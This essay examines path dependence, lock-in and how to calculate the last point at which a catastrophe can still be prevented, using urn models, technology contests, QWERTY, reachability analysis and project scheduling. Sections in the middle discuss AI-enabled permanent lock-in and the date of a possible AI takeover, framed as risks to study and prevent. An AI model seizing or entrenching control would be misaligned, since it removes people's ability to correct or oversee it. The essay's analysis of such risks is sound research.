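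Institutions can be as hard to change as a railway's gauge. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, explains that a shared history lets people form expectations about one another and so coordinate without anyone directing them. He also compares an organisation's codes and channels of information to durable machinery. A new code, like a new gauge, is of little use to the first person who adopts it. But the constraint is rarely absolute. Courts give weight to precedent and still overturn some past decisions, so an early ruling makes later ones more or less likely without determining them.

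Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argues that the role of increasing returns in closing off later choices is overstated. In his view, one choice often rules out another because money, space or time is limited. Easy profits from oil, for example, can destroy a country's incentive to develop other industries. He also cites a history of American health insurance. During the Second World War the government stopped firms from raising wages but not from offering benefits, so they attracted workers with health cover. Workers came to expect it, and the health-care system that developed around employers put individual plans at a disadvantage.

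Increasing returns alone need not close off later choices. Suppose a government considers three projects in turn. Each loses 5 on its own, but each pair gains an extra 6 if both go ahead. One project would lose 5 and two would lose 4, so the government turns down the first and then the second. All three together would gain 3, so when the third comes up, the government can still approve them all, and its earlier refusals have done no lasting harm. A planner who wants to know which of today's choices will limit her later should therefore ask what each one uses up or rules out.

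### Influence that fades and influence that stops

Even if early choices matter more than late ones, there may be no last moment to act. A simple model, the *Pólya urn*, shows why. An urn contains one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. The share of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any level, perhaps 80 per cent in one run and 63 per cent in the next.

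Suppose a planner wants as much maroon as possible and can add one extra maroon ball. The best forecast of the final share is always the present share. If 60 per cent of the balls are maroon, the next ball added has a 60 per cent chance of being maroon, so on average the share stays the same. Her expected gain is therefore the immediate rise in the share. An urn of *n* balls with a maroon share of *x* holds *nx* maroon balls, so one more raises the share from *x* to (*nx* + 1)/(*n* + 1), an increase of (1 − *x*)/(*n* + 1).

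If half of the balls are maroon when she acts, the effect of her ball shrinks like this:

| Balls already in the urn | Gain in expected final share from one extra ball | Extra balls needed to gain 0.167 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 500 |

Someone adding balls to an urn has less influence as the urn fills, though her influence never reaches zero. She has a deadline only if she needs a particular result and has a limited number of balls to add. If she has 50 extra balls and needs a gain of 0.167, she must act before the urn holds more than 100. With 500 extra balls, she could wait until it holds 1,000.

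Page points out that the order of the draws from this urn doesn't matter, since three maroon balls followed by one brown leave it in the same state as one brown followed by three maroon. He therefore says the urn is not path-dependent in the strict sense, although many people use it as the standard example. In real cases order often matters a lot, as it did with the neighbour's key.

Other processes have a sharp last point. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert reproduces some numbers from the later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Each customer gets a payoff of 10 from the technology he prefers and 8 from the other, and either payoff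 rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted that technology.

At first each person chooses the option they prefer, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each new adopter, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing.

Here, by contrast, one extra adoption of A raises its chance of winning by 1 in 42, or about 2.4 percentage points, whether the planner adds it at the beginning or after 400 others, while the contest is still open. When one technology is exactly 21 ahead, an extra adoption of the other can still reopen the contest by cutting the lead to 20. Once the lead reaches 22, one extra adoption changes nothing. From an even start, the contest lasts 441 adoptions on average, but it can end after 21, and nobody can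 tell in advance when it will end.

A planner with more resources can still act after that. When A's lead is 22, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.2 would win back the next customer who prefers B. After a hundred more adoptions, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.2, which is more than B was worth to its first buyer. Arthur warns that governments trying to keep two such technologies in balance have little room for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

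A planner therefore needs some idea of which kind of process she faces before she looks for a last feasible point. She should act soon if it resembles the urn, but a month's delay would make little difference. In a process like Arthur's contest, the same delay might take away her last chance to prevent the catastrophe, and later steps toward the barrier would look no different from earlier ones.

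### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the most famous case of path dependence. In David's account, QWERTY's designer arranged the keys partly to prevent jamming in an early machine that soon went out of use. By then, typing schools and manuals happened to be teaching eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was never widely adopted, although David repeated a claim that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

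Five years later the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious. They cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, too little to justify retraining. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and finds that QWERTY and its national variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place.

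Puffert thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis were right about the cost of switching but did not refute David's explanation of why QWERTY first won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but they didn't show that any had. So early events may well have determined which keyboard people use, even if the result did them little harm.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice is hard to reverse but does no harm. In the second, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people could have known that an alternative was better and had a feasible way to get it, but still ended up with the worse option. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt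 that anyone has found a real case of the third.

In Arthur's example, the first customer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, so he and everyone after him choose A. But B improves faster as more people adopt it, and after 90 adoptions each, B would be worth 31 to the next customer and A only 19. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that customers would keep choosing A, because someone who owned B and foresaw its later value could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

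They also use the contest between the Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but that lead did not settle the contest. VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, enough for a whole football game, and it was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch. Puffert reports that other researchers agree playing time mattered but find that increasing returns reinforced the result, because manufacturers and shops backed VHS when they saw others backing it.

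The three degrees help distinguish the catastrophes that planning could have prevented. In a second-degree case, a planner who reasoned backward at the time would have found nothing, because nobody yet knew the relevant links. Backchaining can help only where someone could know enough while there was still time to act. If Liebowitz and Margolis were right that people hardly ever miss such chances, the method would rarely be useful. But the remedy they describe requires someone who can own the better outcome and charge for it. Nobody can sell the absence of a nuclear war, and many of the people who would benefit from it haven't been born, so missed chances to prevent one are probably much more common than missed chances in the market for video recorders.

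### When options grow with time

Path dependence doesn't necessarily reduce later options. Page describes a variant of the urn in which every draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. If maroon gets ahead, maroon draws become more frequent and add more brown balls, so the urn drifts back toward half and half whatever happened early on. Politics may sometimes work this way, because a victory for one party can provoke its opponents to organise.

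Page also cites a theorem that makes permanent effects harder to claim. Suppose a process has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from any state to any other. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began. Anyone who thinks an event will matter forever therefore has to explain which of these conditions fails. Extinction clearly breaks the third, because there is no route back. It takes more argument to show that a bad law or a bad government has permanent effects, although those effects can still outlast everyone now alive.

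Meanwhile, people may develop new ways to prevent the catastrophe. In 1950 nobody could have changed the path of an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. If an asteroid of similar size were going to hit the Earth in 2100, planners in 2022 would have had 72 fewer years to stop it than planners in 1950, but a much better chance of succeeding.

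Political attention can grow as well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. A few governments restricted spray cans, but a global agreement was out of reach. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. By then more of the gases were in the air, where they stay for decades, so the physical problem had become harder even though political agreement had become easier. A planner who watched only the atmosphere would have thought her chances of preventing the damage were steadily getting worse.

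People stuck with an arrangement can sometimes leave it when it breaks down. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects often can't, because pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and kills the predators. Neighbouring farms would all have to stop spraying together. But pests become resistant to pesticides, and Puffert reports that this has sometimes freed farmers to switch.

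Whether delay hurts depends on which grows faster, the problem or people's ability to deal with it. A planner has to estimate both, because she can't assume that she will never have more options than she has today.

### Knowing too little, then being unable to act

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem known as *Collingridge's dilemma* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

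The Collingridge dilemma is a serious objection to backchaining, which has to start from a catastrophe that somebody has thought of. If Collingridge is right, the last feasible point for preventing harm from a new technology may pass before anyone thinks of the harm. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out badly, which planners can do without foreseeing the particular catastrophe.

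Leaded petrol shows that the dilemma is only a tendency. American public-health scientists warned about the fuel in the mid-1920s, when it had been on sale for only a few years, but companies went on selling it for half a century. By the 1970s refineries and engines around the world depended on it, which should have made it very hard to get rid of. Governments phased it out anyway, although Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, didn't stop until 2021. The early warnings had been good enough to justify caution, but the willingness to act on them was missing. A planner who blames every late response on ignorance will overlook this sort of failure.

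### Recognising a branching point

Some political scientists think that history has short decisive periods separated by long stretches in which little can change. In a 2007 article in *World Politics*, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined a *critical juncture* as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Existing institutions normally leave little room for choice. After a war, a revolution or an economic collapse, these constraints may loosen for a while, and the decisions people make then will constrain them for a long time afterwards. The period is short relative to how long its effects last, so two years of constitutional negotiation would count as short if the result shaped a country's politics for a century.

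On this theory, room for action can open, close and open again, rather than shrinking steadily or closing for good. A planner who misses one juncture may get another, but may waste effort by pushing hard between them. Capoccia and Kelemen also allow that a juncture can end without change. People may have had a real chance to change course and failed to take it, so looking only for dramatic changes would miss some of these chances.

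Historians find these periods by reconstructing the options that decision-makers had and asking what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A planner has to find them without knowing how things will turn out. One of Page's urns is an easy case. It holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball and puts it back, repeating this until the same colour comes up three times in a row, and then removes the other ball permanently. Anyone who knows the rule can see that after two maroon draws in a row, the next draw has an even chance of eliminating the brown ball.

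In real processes, no one is given a rule that shows which later choices an earlier one will close off. When the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway chose their engineers, they could see that they were also choosing a gauge, because a rival team had proposed one of 5 feet 6 inches. They could hardly have foreseen that their choice would set the gauge for railways on other continents, since many early builders thought of railways as serving only local needs. Puffert calls this the most fateful of the accidents in the history of railway gauges.

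It is also easy to overestimate how decisive a moment is, because people living through a crisis tend to feel that everything depends on it. Some changes have no decisive moment. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen and others have shown that institutions can change beyond recognition through decades of revisions that each seemed minor at the time.

A planner can still watch for circumstances in which choices are likely to last, such as a first project that others will copy, a standard that many people are about to adopt, an irreversible investment, or a suspension of the usual rules. These signs will produce false alarms, and some important choices in the past showed none of them. But they would probably have drawn attention to the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which was intended as the model for a new kind of transport.

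### Blocked paths that lead to the same place

An event can change what happens next without changing where things end up. Page illustrates this with the westward expansion of the United States. Whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold miners went first affected which regions filled up first. But he suggests that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even if nobody had found gold there. If he is right, a planner who hid the gold to prevent California's settlement would at most have delayed it.

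The history of the car shows how hard it can be to tell whether blocking a step would have made a lasting difference. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s. Arthur suggests steam might have been the better technology if engineers had developed it as far. In his account, petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Page thinks petrol would have won almost every time if history were rerun a million times, because farmers could carry petrol home in a can, electricity was available only in cities, and most Americans lived in the country.

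If Arthur is right, someone could have changed the outcome by influencing a few manufacturers at the right moment, whereas Page's view implies that other manufacturers would have done the same thing a little later. Comparing places that made the choice separately can help decide between the two views. Railway gauges differ from country to country, which suggests that accidents decided them. Petrol cars won in both Europe and America, which gives Page some support, although engineers copied each other across the Atlantic.

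Before blocking a step, a planner can ask what is pushing events toward it and whether that pressure would remain afterwards. Stopping a company may be enough if its ambition was behind a dangerous project, but if there is a large market for the product, another company will probably take over, and stopping the first one only delays the danger. The delay can still be useful, but a planner who believes she has closed the path permanently may stop working when she needs to continue.

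### Lock-in that might never end

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill disputes the view that the effects of everything short of human extinction will always fade. Over long enough periods, the effects of almost everything people do do seem to fade: empires fall, laws lapse and religions split. If this will always be so, human extinction may be the only event whose effects last, and no other choice closes off the distant future.

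He first argues that human extinction may be less special than it looks. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, there is a 75 per cent chance that somebody would replace humanity. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. These figures are guesses, since Earth has produced only one technological civilisation, but they illustrate how a similar outcome might still be reached by another route.

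MacAskill then argues that the effects of other events could last just as long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several reasons why past regimes ended: foreign powers intervened, rulers aged and died, and new technologies or social changes favoured new values. Advanced AI might remove these causes. MacAskill summarises how a power that dominated the world could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would build an AI system whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and give that system authority over the machines that did the work of soldiers and police. It would keep copies of the system in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal, as if Americans could bring back James Madison and ask him what he had meant.

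Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. This definition is broader than a state that is very hard or impossible to leave. It includes a dictator who could give up power at any time but never will, and a society that keeps changing within a narrow range. MacAskill acknowledges that there is no clear cutoff, because the definition doesn't specify how much the uncertainty has to fall. Another difficulty is that a forecaster's uncertainty can fall because she has learned something, even if what people can do hasn't changed.

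MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and others who take lock-in seriously have been less sure of it. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued on his blog Cold Takes that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it. He could link only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Finnveden and Shulman.

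A fuller argument now exists, but no one has ever observed an institution of this kind. It could last only if its builders gave the AI system exactly the goal they intended, no rival were strong enough to destroy it, and whoever controlled it at the start wanted it to be permanent. MacAskill's main evidence for the third condition is how often rulers have tried to entrench themselves and suppress competing beliefs. Most of them eventually failed, though they lacked the technology he has in mind.

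He also argues that rulers wouldn't need permanent control at the outset. A world government that was very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those to secure forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It would mean the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent.

Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one term to the next. If the government has a one in ten chance of falling in every term, it will eventually fall, and its chance of surviving ten terms, or some 10,000 years, is about 35 per cent. If it starts with the same risk but halves it each term, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The two governments would be equally likely to fall in their first decade, so an opponent could not tell them apart by how secure they seemed. She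 would have to find out what each was doing to make the next term safer.

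## What makes a point the last feasible one

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return for an AI takeover as the day when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He sketches three ways that day could come while people still hold political power.

Later in the essay he describes it as the date when the group has significantly less influence over the future than it used to. The two descriptions can give different dates, because a group whose influence falls from very large to moderate has significantly less than before but can still reduce the risk. He also notes that AI isn't the only thing that could end someone's influence. A person deciding whether to start a long degree should think about nuclear wars and pandemics too.

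### The falling ball

In an online comment on *The date of AI Takeover*, a critic objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The critic's example was a 1 kg ball falling to the ground. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without knowing what is available to stop it.

Suppose the means is a net. The critic rated the net by the force it could withstand, but the ball's weight is the same 9.8 newtons all the way down. What grows during the fall is the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed. Without air resistance, a 1 kg ball has a momentum of 9.8*t* kg·m/s after *t* seconds, so a net that can stop 49 kg·m/s works until 5.0 seconds. If the ball falls from 200 metres, it lands after about 6.4 seconds. Other nets have other deadlines:

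| Momentum the net can stop | Last moment it works | Height of the ball then |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6 kg·m/s | 2.0 s | 180 m |
| 49 kg·m/s | 5.0 s | 78 m |
| 60 kg·m/s | 6.1 s | 16 m |
| 70 kg·m/s | 6.4 s | 0 m (landing) |

These are the last moments at which the net can catch the ball. If the 49 kg·m/s net takes two seconds to spread, someone has to decide to spread it by 3.0 seconds.

Someone deciding how strong a net to buy can work out the point of no return for each option, as in the table, and ask whether the extra seconds are worth the price. The critic thought it would be odd to base this decision on the point of no return, because that point depends on the net. The objection is fair if she works out the point for only one net.

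Kokotajlo agreed that the point is relative, and replied that he had defined it for a "we" with some amount of influence. Another participant thought his opening sentence had already covered the objection, since it refers to an ability. I don't think this is enough, because naming the group only identifies who would be trying to prevent the catastrophe.

The last feasible point depends on the means a group has to prevent the catastrophe, and on whether it could get better ones. A dozen researchers with no political contacts may have an earlier deadline than the same dozen would if a minister listened to them.

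### Whether influence runs out on a particular day

The critic also doubted that real influence ever ends at an identifiable moment. On this view, people lose their chances gradually, and someone pessimistic about AI should think that most of those chances are already gone. Some were lost when OpenAI was founded, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The critic also counted it as a lost chance that Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, and Samuel Butler, who wrote about machines evolving, were two different people.

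Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence a group has now. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when it loses most of what it has left, so by definition that point can't already have passed.

This stops the regress, but it can produce a deadline that never arrives. Suppose a group could cut the probability of a catastrophe by 40 percentage points if it acted now, and that this figure halves every year. If the point of no return comes when a tenth of the group's present influence remains, it is about three years and four months away. If the group recalculates a year from now, it will still be three years and four months away. A fixed threshold avoids this problem. If the point of no return comes when the group can no longer cut the probability by at least 5 points, the deadline is three years away now and will be two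 years away next year.

A fixed threshold also sets a deadline when the decline is continuous, contrary to the claim that there is then no date to find. Requiring a particular gain did the same for the planner with the urn. The date is more useful when the decline is steep, because it then depends less on the threshold chosen. If a plan's chance of success falls evenly from 90 to 50 per cent over forty years, a planner who requires 80 per cent has ten years and one who requires 70 per cent has twenty. If the same fall takes a month, their deadlines are about a week apart, and they can plan together without agreeing on how much risk to take.

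The critic thought that a sharp point of no return would be surprising and need an explanation. Sometimes there is an explanation, such as a net breaking, or one technology in Arthur's contest gaining a large enough lead that every new customer chooses it. If nobody can give such an explanation, a planner should distrust a single date and state a range.

Another participant raised the problem of what it means to say that someone *could* do something. In the loosest sense there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always sit down at a computer and happen to type the code of a safe AI system. Likewise, a person standing beside a bomb with a six-digit code can physically enter the right digits in the last few seconds, but she doesn't know them, and a guess has a one in a million chance of being right. The means should therefore include only plans a person could choose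 with what she knows at the time, and their chances of success should reflect her uncertainty.

### An exact definition

Let *M* be the actor's means, understood as the set of plans she can carry out. A plan can respond to news, so it is a rule (mathematicians call it a *policy*) for what to do in each situation she might observe. She carries on as usual until time *s* and then starts a policy π. Let *P*(*s*, π) be the probability that this avoids the catastrophe, and let β be the lowest probability she will accept, which is 1 minus her risk tolerance. Then:

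*Last feasible point* = the latest *s* for which some π in *M* has *P*(*s*, π) ≥ β

She has no last feasible point if no start time meets the condition, because her means were never enough. She also has no deadline if every start time meets it, however late.

Adding to her means can never make the last feasible point earlier, because every policy that worked before is still available, so every start time that was feasible remains feasible. Raising β can never make the point later, because any start time that gives her at least a 90 per cent chance of success also meets a 50 per cent standard.

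The example of the split pipe shows both effects. The family is four hours from the valve, and the neighbour is ten minutes away. The chance of a thaw before nine is again one in ten. Suppose the chance rises to one in two by noon.

| Means | 90 per cent chance of a dry house | 50 per cent chance of a dry house |
|---|---|---|
| Drive home | 5:00 | 8:00 |
| Drive home or ring the neighbour | 8:50 | 11:50 |

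The proof about means assumes that everything else stays the same, which isn't always true. A country that acquires a new weapon may frighten its rival into attacking sooner, which could move the country's last feasible point for preventing a war earlier. The weapon has then changed the process as well as the means, so the planner has to calculate *P* again.

The probabilities also depend on what the planner knows when she calculates them. Suppose the family works out at dawn that it must ring the neighbour by 8:50 to have a 90 per cent chance, and then forgets. At nine o'clock the ground is still frozen hard. The deadline has passed, but the early thaw that the family had allowed for hasn't happened, and if the neighbour sets off now he will very probably reach the valve in time. A planner who has missed a last feasible point should therefore recalculate before she gives up.

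### Start times with a gap between them

The feasible start times can have a gap in the middle, so that action works if it starts early or late but not in between. People tend to picture only a period when action works, followed by a period when it doesn't.

Suppose water is leaking through a river embankment. Volunteers with sandbags can seal the leak if they start by 11 a.m., after which the water runs too fast for them. At 3 p.m. a barge carrying stone will pass, and its crew could seal the leak if they started by 6 p.m. The feasible start times run up to 11 a.m. and then from 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. At 1 p.m. no one can start anything that will work, but the last feasible point is still five hours away. Someone who checked only whether she could act at that moment would wrongly conclude that the flood could no longer be prevented.

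She could also treat "wait for the barge, then use the stone" as a policy she starts at one o'clock. The gap then disappears, and the last feasible point stays at 6 p.m.

The last feasible point depends on whether the barge is coming anyway. If it comes only when somebody orders it by noon, placing the order is the first step of the plan, and the last feasible point is noon. People who hope for a future technology often overlook a deadline like this one. They may be right that a remedy could exist in twenty years, but wrong to assume it will arrive unless they know who is developing it.

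### One obstacle with two last points

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) toward a fallen tree, and the driver can brake at 8 m/s². Her stopping distance is her speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres.

She could also steer around it. Suppose that moving 2 metres sideways is enough and that the car can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s². The time this takes is the square root of 2 × 2 / 6, or about 0.82 seconds, and in that time the car travels a little over 24 metres. (This leaves out the delay in the steering and the need to straighten up afterwards.)

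The last point at which a driver can avoid the tree is 56 metres away if she can only brake, and about 24 metres away if she can also swerve. Between those points, braking will make the crash less severe, but only steering will prevent it. If she takes a second to react, the car covers another 30 metres first, so she has to notice the tree at 86 metres to brake in time, or at about 54 to swerve.

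Swerving gives the later point only at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to it. At 10 metres per second she can stop in about 6 metres but needs about 8 to swerve. The two distances are equal at about 13 metres per second, or 47 kilometres an hour. A planner who learned in a slow crisis which remedy could be left until last may therefore choose the wrong one in a fast crisis.

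The last feasible point also depends on how reliable the remaining options are. Suppose the brakes work 99 times in 100, but there is a one in five chance that another car is in the next lane. A driver who requires a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a crash has to brake by 56 metres, while one who accepts 75 per cent can wait until 24 metres and swerve. Two people who agree about the physics may therefore disagree about whether it is too late, because they differ over which manoeuvres count and how sure they want to be.

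### States from which nobody can turn back

Engineers usually look for a region of states rather than a date. The *state* of the car is its distance from the tree and its speed. If the driver can only brake, a crash is unavoidable whenever the distance is less than the speed squared divided by 16. This rule covers every approach to the tree, and the last feasible point on any drive is the moment just before the car enters the region where a crash is unavoidable. The driver can tell where she is relative to that region from the speedometer and the road ahead, without knowing when the drive began.

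Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how to compute such regions. The analyst starts from a *target set*, which here contains the states that count as the catastrophe, and works backward to the states that lead into it, which form the *backward reachable set*. In their example, the target set contains every state in which two aircraft in flight are within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation the American aviation regulator requires. The backward reachable set contains the states from which they could end up that close despite the best possible control.

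Let *K* be the catastrophe, *x* the present state, and *a* a complete course of action. In the simplest case nobody else interferes, and the states from which the catastrophe is unavoidable within a time *T* are:

*R*(*T*) = { *x* : for every *a*, the path from *x* enters *K* at some time between 0 and *T* }

If the definition used "for some *a*" instead of "for every *a*", the set would contain every state from which a catastrophe is *possible*. A car on an empty road a kilometre from the tree is in that larger set, since its driver could keep going and hit the tree. A planner who confuses the two sets will think she has passed the point of no return when a catastrophe is possible but not yet inevitable.

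Bansal and colleagues distinguish states that lead into the target set at exactly the end of the period from states that lead into it at any time during the period. They call the second group a *backward reachable tube*. The tube is the right set to use for a catastrophe, because a car that hits a tree after two seconds has still crashed, even if it is clear of the tree after four.

The *viability kernel* approaches the problem from the other side. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, apply it to the question of how people can stay within environmental and social limits. If *Y* is the set of acceptable states, its viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable forever:

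Viab(*Y*) = { *x* in *Y* : for some *a*, the path from *x* stays in *Y* at all later times }

If *Y* contains everything except the catastrophe, and nobody interferes, the kernel is the set of states from which the catastrophe can still be avoided indefinitely. For the driver who can only brake, those are the states in which the distance is at least the speed squared divided by 16.

A system can already be outside the kernel while everything still looks fine. Kittel and colleagues use *abyss* for the states from which a system can return to the desirable region only a finite number of times, and they call the part of an abyss inside the desirable region *sunny*. The car 20 metres from the tree, with a driver who can only brake, is in such a state because it hasn't hit the tree yet but she can no longer prevent the collision.

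Leaving the kernel isn't always final. A household that will miss next month's rent whatever it does has left the kernel of "the rent is always paid", but it may be able to pay again by summer. The states from which a system can reach a chosen target in a finite time form the target's *capture basin*. Kittel and colleagues call the worst states *trenches*, because no course of action leads from them back to the desirable region. The last point for avoiding harm altogether can therefore come well before the last point for recovering from it, except in the case of extinction, where recovery is impossible.

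Kittel and colleagues also distinguish safety that needs constant effort from safety that doesn't. A *shelter* is a set of states in which the system stays acceptable if everyone leaves it alone. The family's house is in a shelter when the water is off and the pipes are empty. If someone has to keep the boiler going all winter, the house is only manageable.

This leads to a kind of deadline that can't be worked out from the date of a catastrophe. For example, a patient can either stay well for as long as she takes a daily medicine, or have an operation that will make her ill for a month and then cure her. Kittel and colleagues call this choice between uninterrupted health now and safety that no longer depends on the medicine a *lake dilemma*. If surgeons won't operate on anyone over sixty, she has a deadline for choosing, even though nothing bad will happen on her sixtieth birthday. After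 that, she can stay well only while the medicine lasts. A society that relies on permanent vigilance against a danger may be letting a similar deadline pass.

### When someone else can push toward the catastrophe

Trees don't move, but other drivers do. Bansal and colleagues deal with this by treating the problem as a game. The first player chooses controls *a* to steer away from the target set, and the second uses a strategy γ to steer toward it. The states from which the first player cannot be sure of escaping are:

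*R*(*T*) = { *x* : for some γ, for every *a*, the path from *x* enters *K* at some time between 0 and *T* }

The second player can't see the future, so he can't respond differently to two courses of action until they diverge. But he sees what the first player is doing at each instant and can react at once, and this small advantage makes the result a worst case. From any state outside *R*(*T*), the first player can avoid the catastrophe for time *T* whatever the second player does, and the calculation also gives her the controls to use.

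For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one behind the other. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes a second to react and has no room to swerve. If the driver in front is certain to keep a steady speed, almost any gap will do. If he might brake as hard as he can at any moment, the gap has to be at least 30 metres, because the car behind covers that distance before it starts to slow. If he can brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be about 41 metres. In general, the last feasible point moves earlier as the opponent's means grow and later as one's own grow.

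Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, computed such a region for a self-driving car and a car with a human driver. The region is shaped like a pear because a car can swing its front out of the way faster than its rear. The self-driving car is in danger in front of the human's car when the human's car is faster, and directly behind it when the self-driving car is faster, because the human might brake suddenly. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and grip because they wanted a region that held for all future time, which they could compute when the human's car was no more capable than the self-driving car.

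They also explain why working backward helps here. An analyst who works forward and assumes that the robot will not react has to avoid every place the other car might reach. In the two-car example, a driver who imagined herself continuing at 30 metres per second for five seconds while the car in front stopped would think she needed a gap of about 94 metres. She needs only 30, because she will brake too. Planners can make the same mistake with slower dangers if they assume that everyone else will go on as before, and they will then announce that it is too late when it isn't.

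Leung and colleagues compared three controllers in trials where a full-sized self-driving car had to swap lanes with a virtual car that a person steered by joystick, sometimes straight at it. One controller followed its planned route and didn't react to the other car. Another switched to the most extreme avoiding manoeuvre whenever it came near the edge of the region, and swung far out of its lane. Their own controller ruled out only the steering and braking that would have made the situation less safe, and it kept the car closer to its route. It began ruling these out slightly before the edge because their model of the cars was only approximate.

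Assuming the worst case is right for an enemy and often sensible for a careless driver, but it is less suitable for the weather, which has no intent to cause harm. Bansal and colleagues note that analysts may treat a disturbance as an opponent because one of the possible disturbances will be the worst. But this amounts to setting β at 1 for everything the model allows, and a planner who requires a guarantee against every conceivable event may find that she never had a feasible start time. She can instead assign probabilities to the disturbances and look for the states from which no policy avoids the catastrophe with a probability of at least β.

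Either way, the calculation quickly becomes very large, because the usual method divides the possible states into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Leung and colleagues needed seven variables to describe two cars. Even a coarse grid, with no more than 13 values for each variable, had about 10 million points, and the computation took some 16 hours on a desktop processor. An economy or an arms race has far more than seven variables, so anyone calculating a last feasible point for one has to choose the few that matter most.

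## Calculating the latest date to act, with climate policy as the worked case

The simplest way to find a last feasible point is to subtract the lead time from the date of the catastrophe. Lead time usually includes the time people need to notice the danger, decide what to do, build the remedy and wait for it to work. If a catastrophe is ten years away and these stages take one, two, three and one years, the lead time is seven years, so the first stage has to start within three years.

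Adding up the stages gives the wrong answer when some of the work can go on at the same time. Project managers deal with this by *critical-path scheduling*, a method that the companies DuPont and Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. Suppose a coastal town expects the sea to start coming over its old wall in January 2040 and wants a flood barrier working by then. The planner starts from that date and works backward through the tasks, a step called the *backward pass*:

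| Task | Years | Has to wait for | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the coast | 1 | nothing | January 2031 |
| Raise the money | 3 | the survey | January 2032 |
| Design the barrier | 2 | the survey | January 2033 |
| Build it | 4 | the money and the design | January 2035 |
| Test it and train the crew | 1 | the building work | January 2039 |

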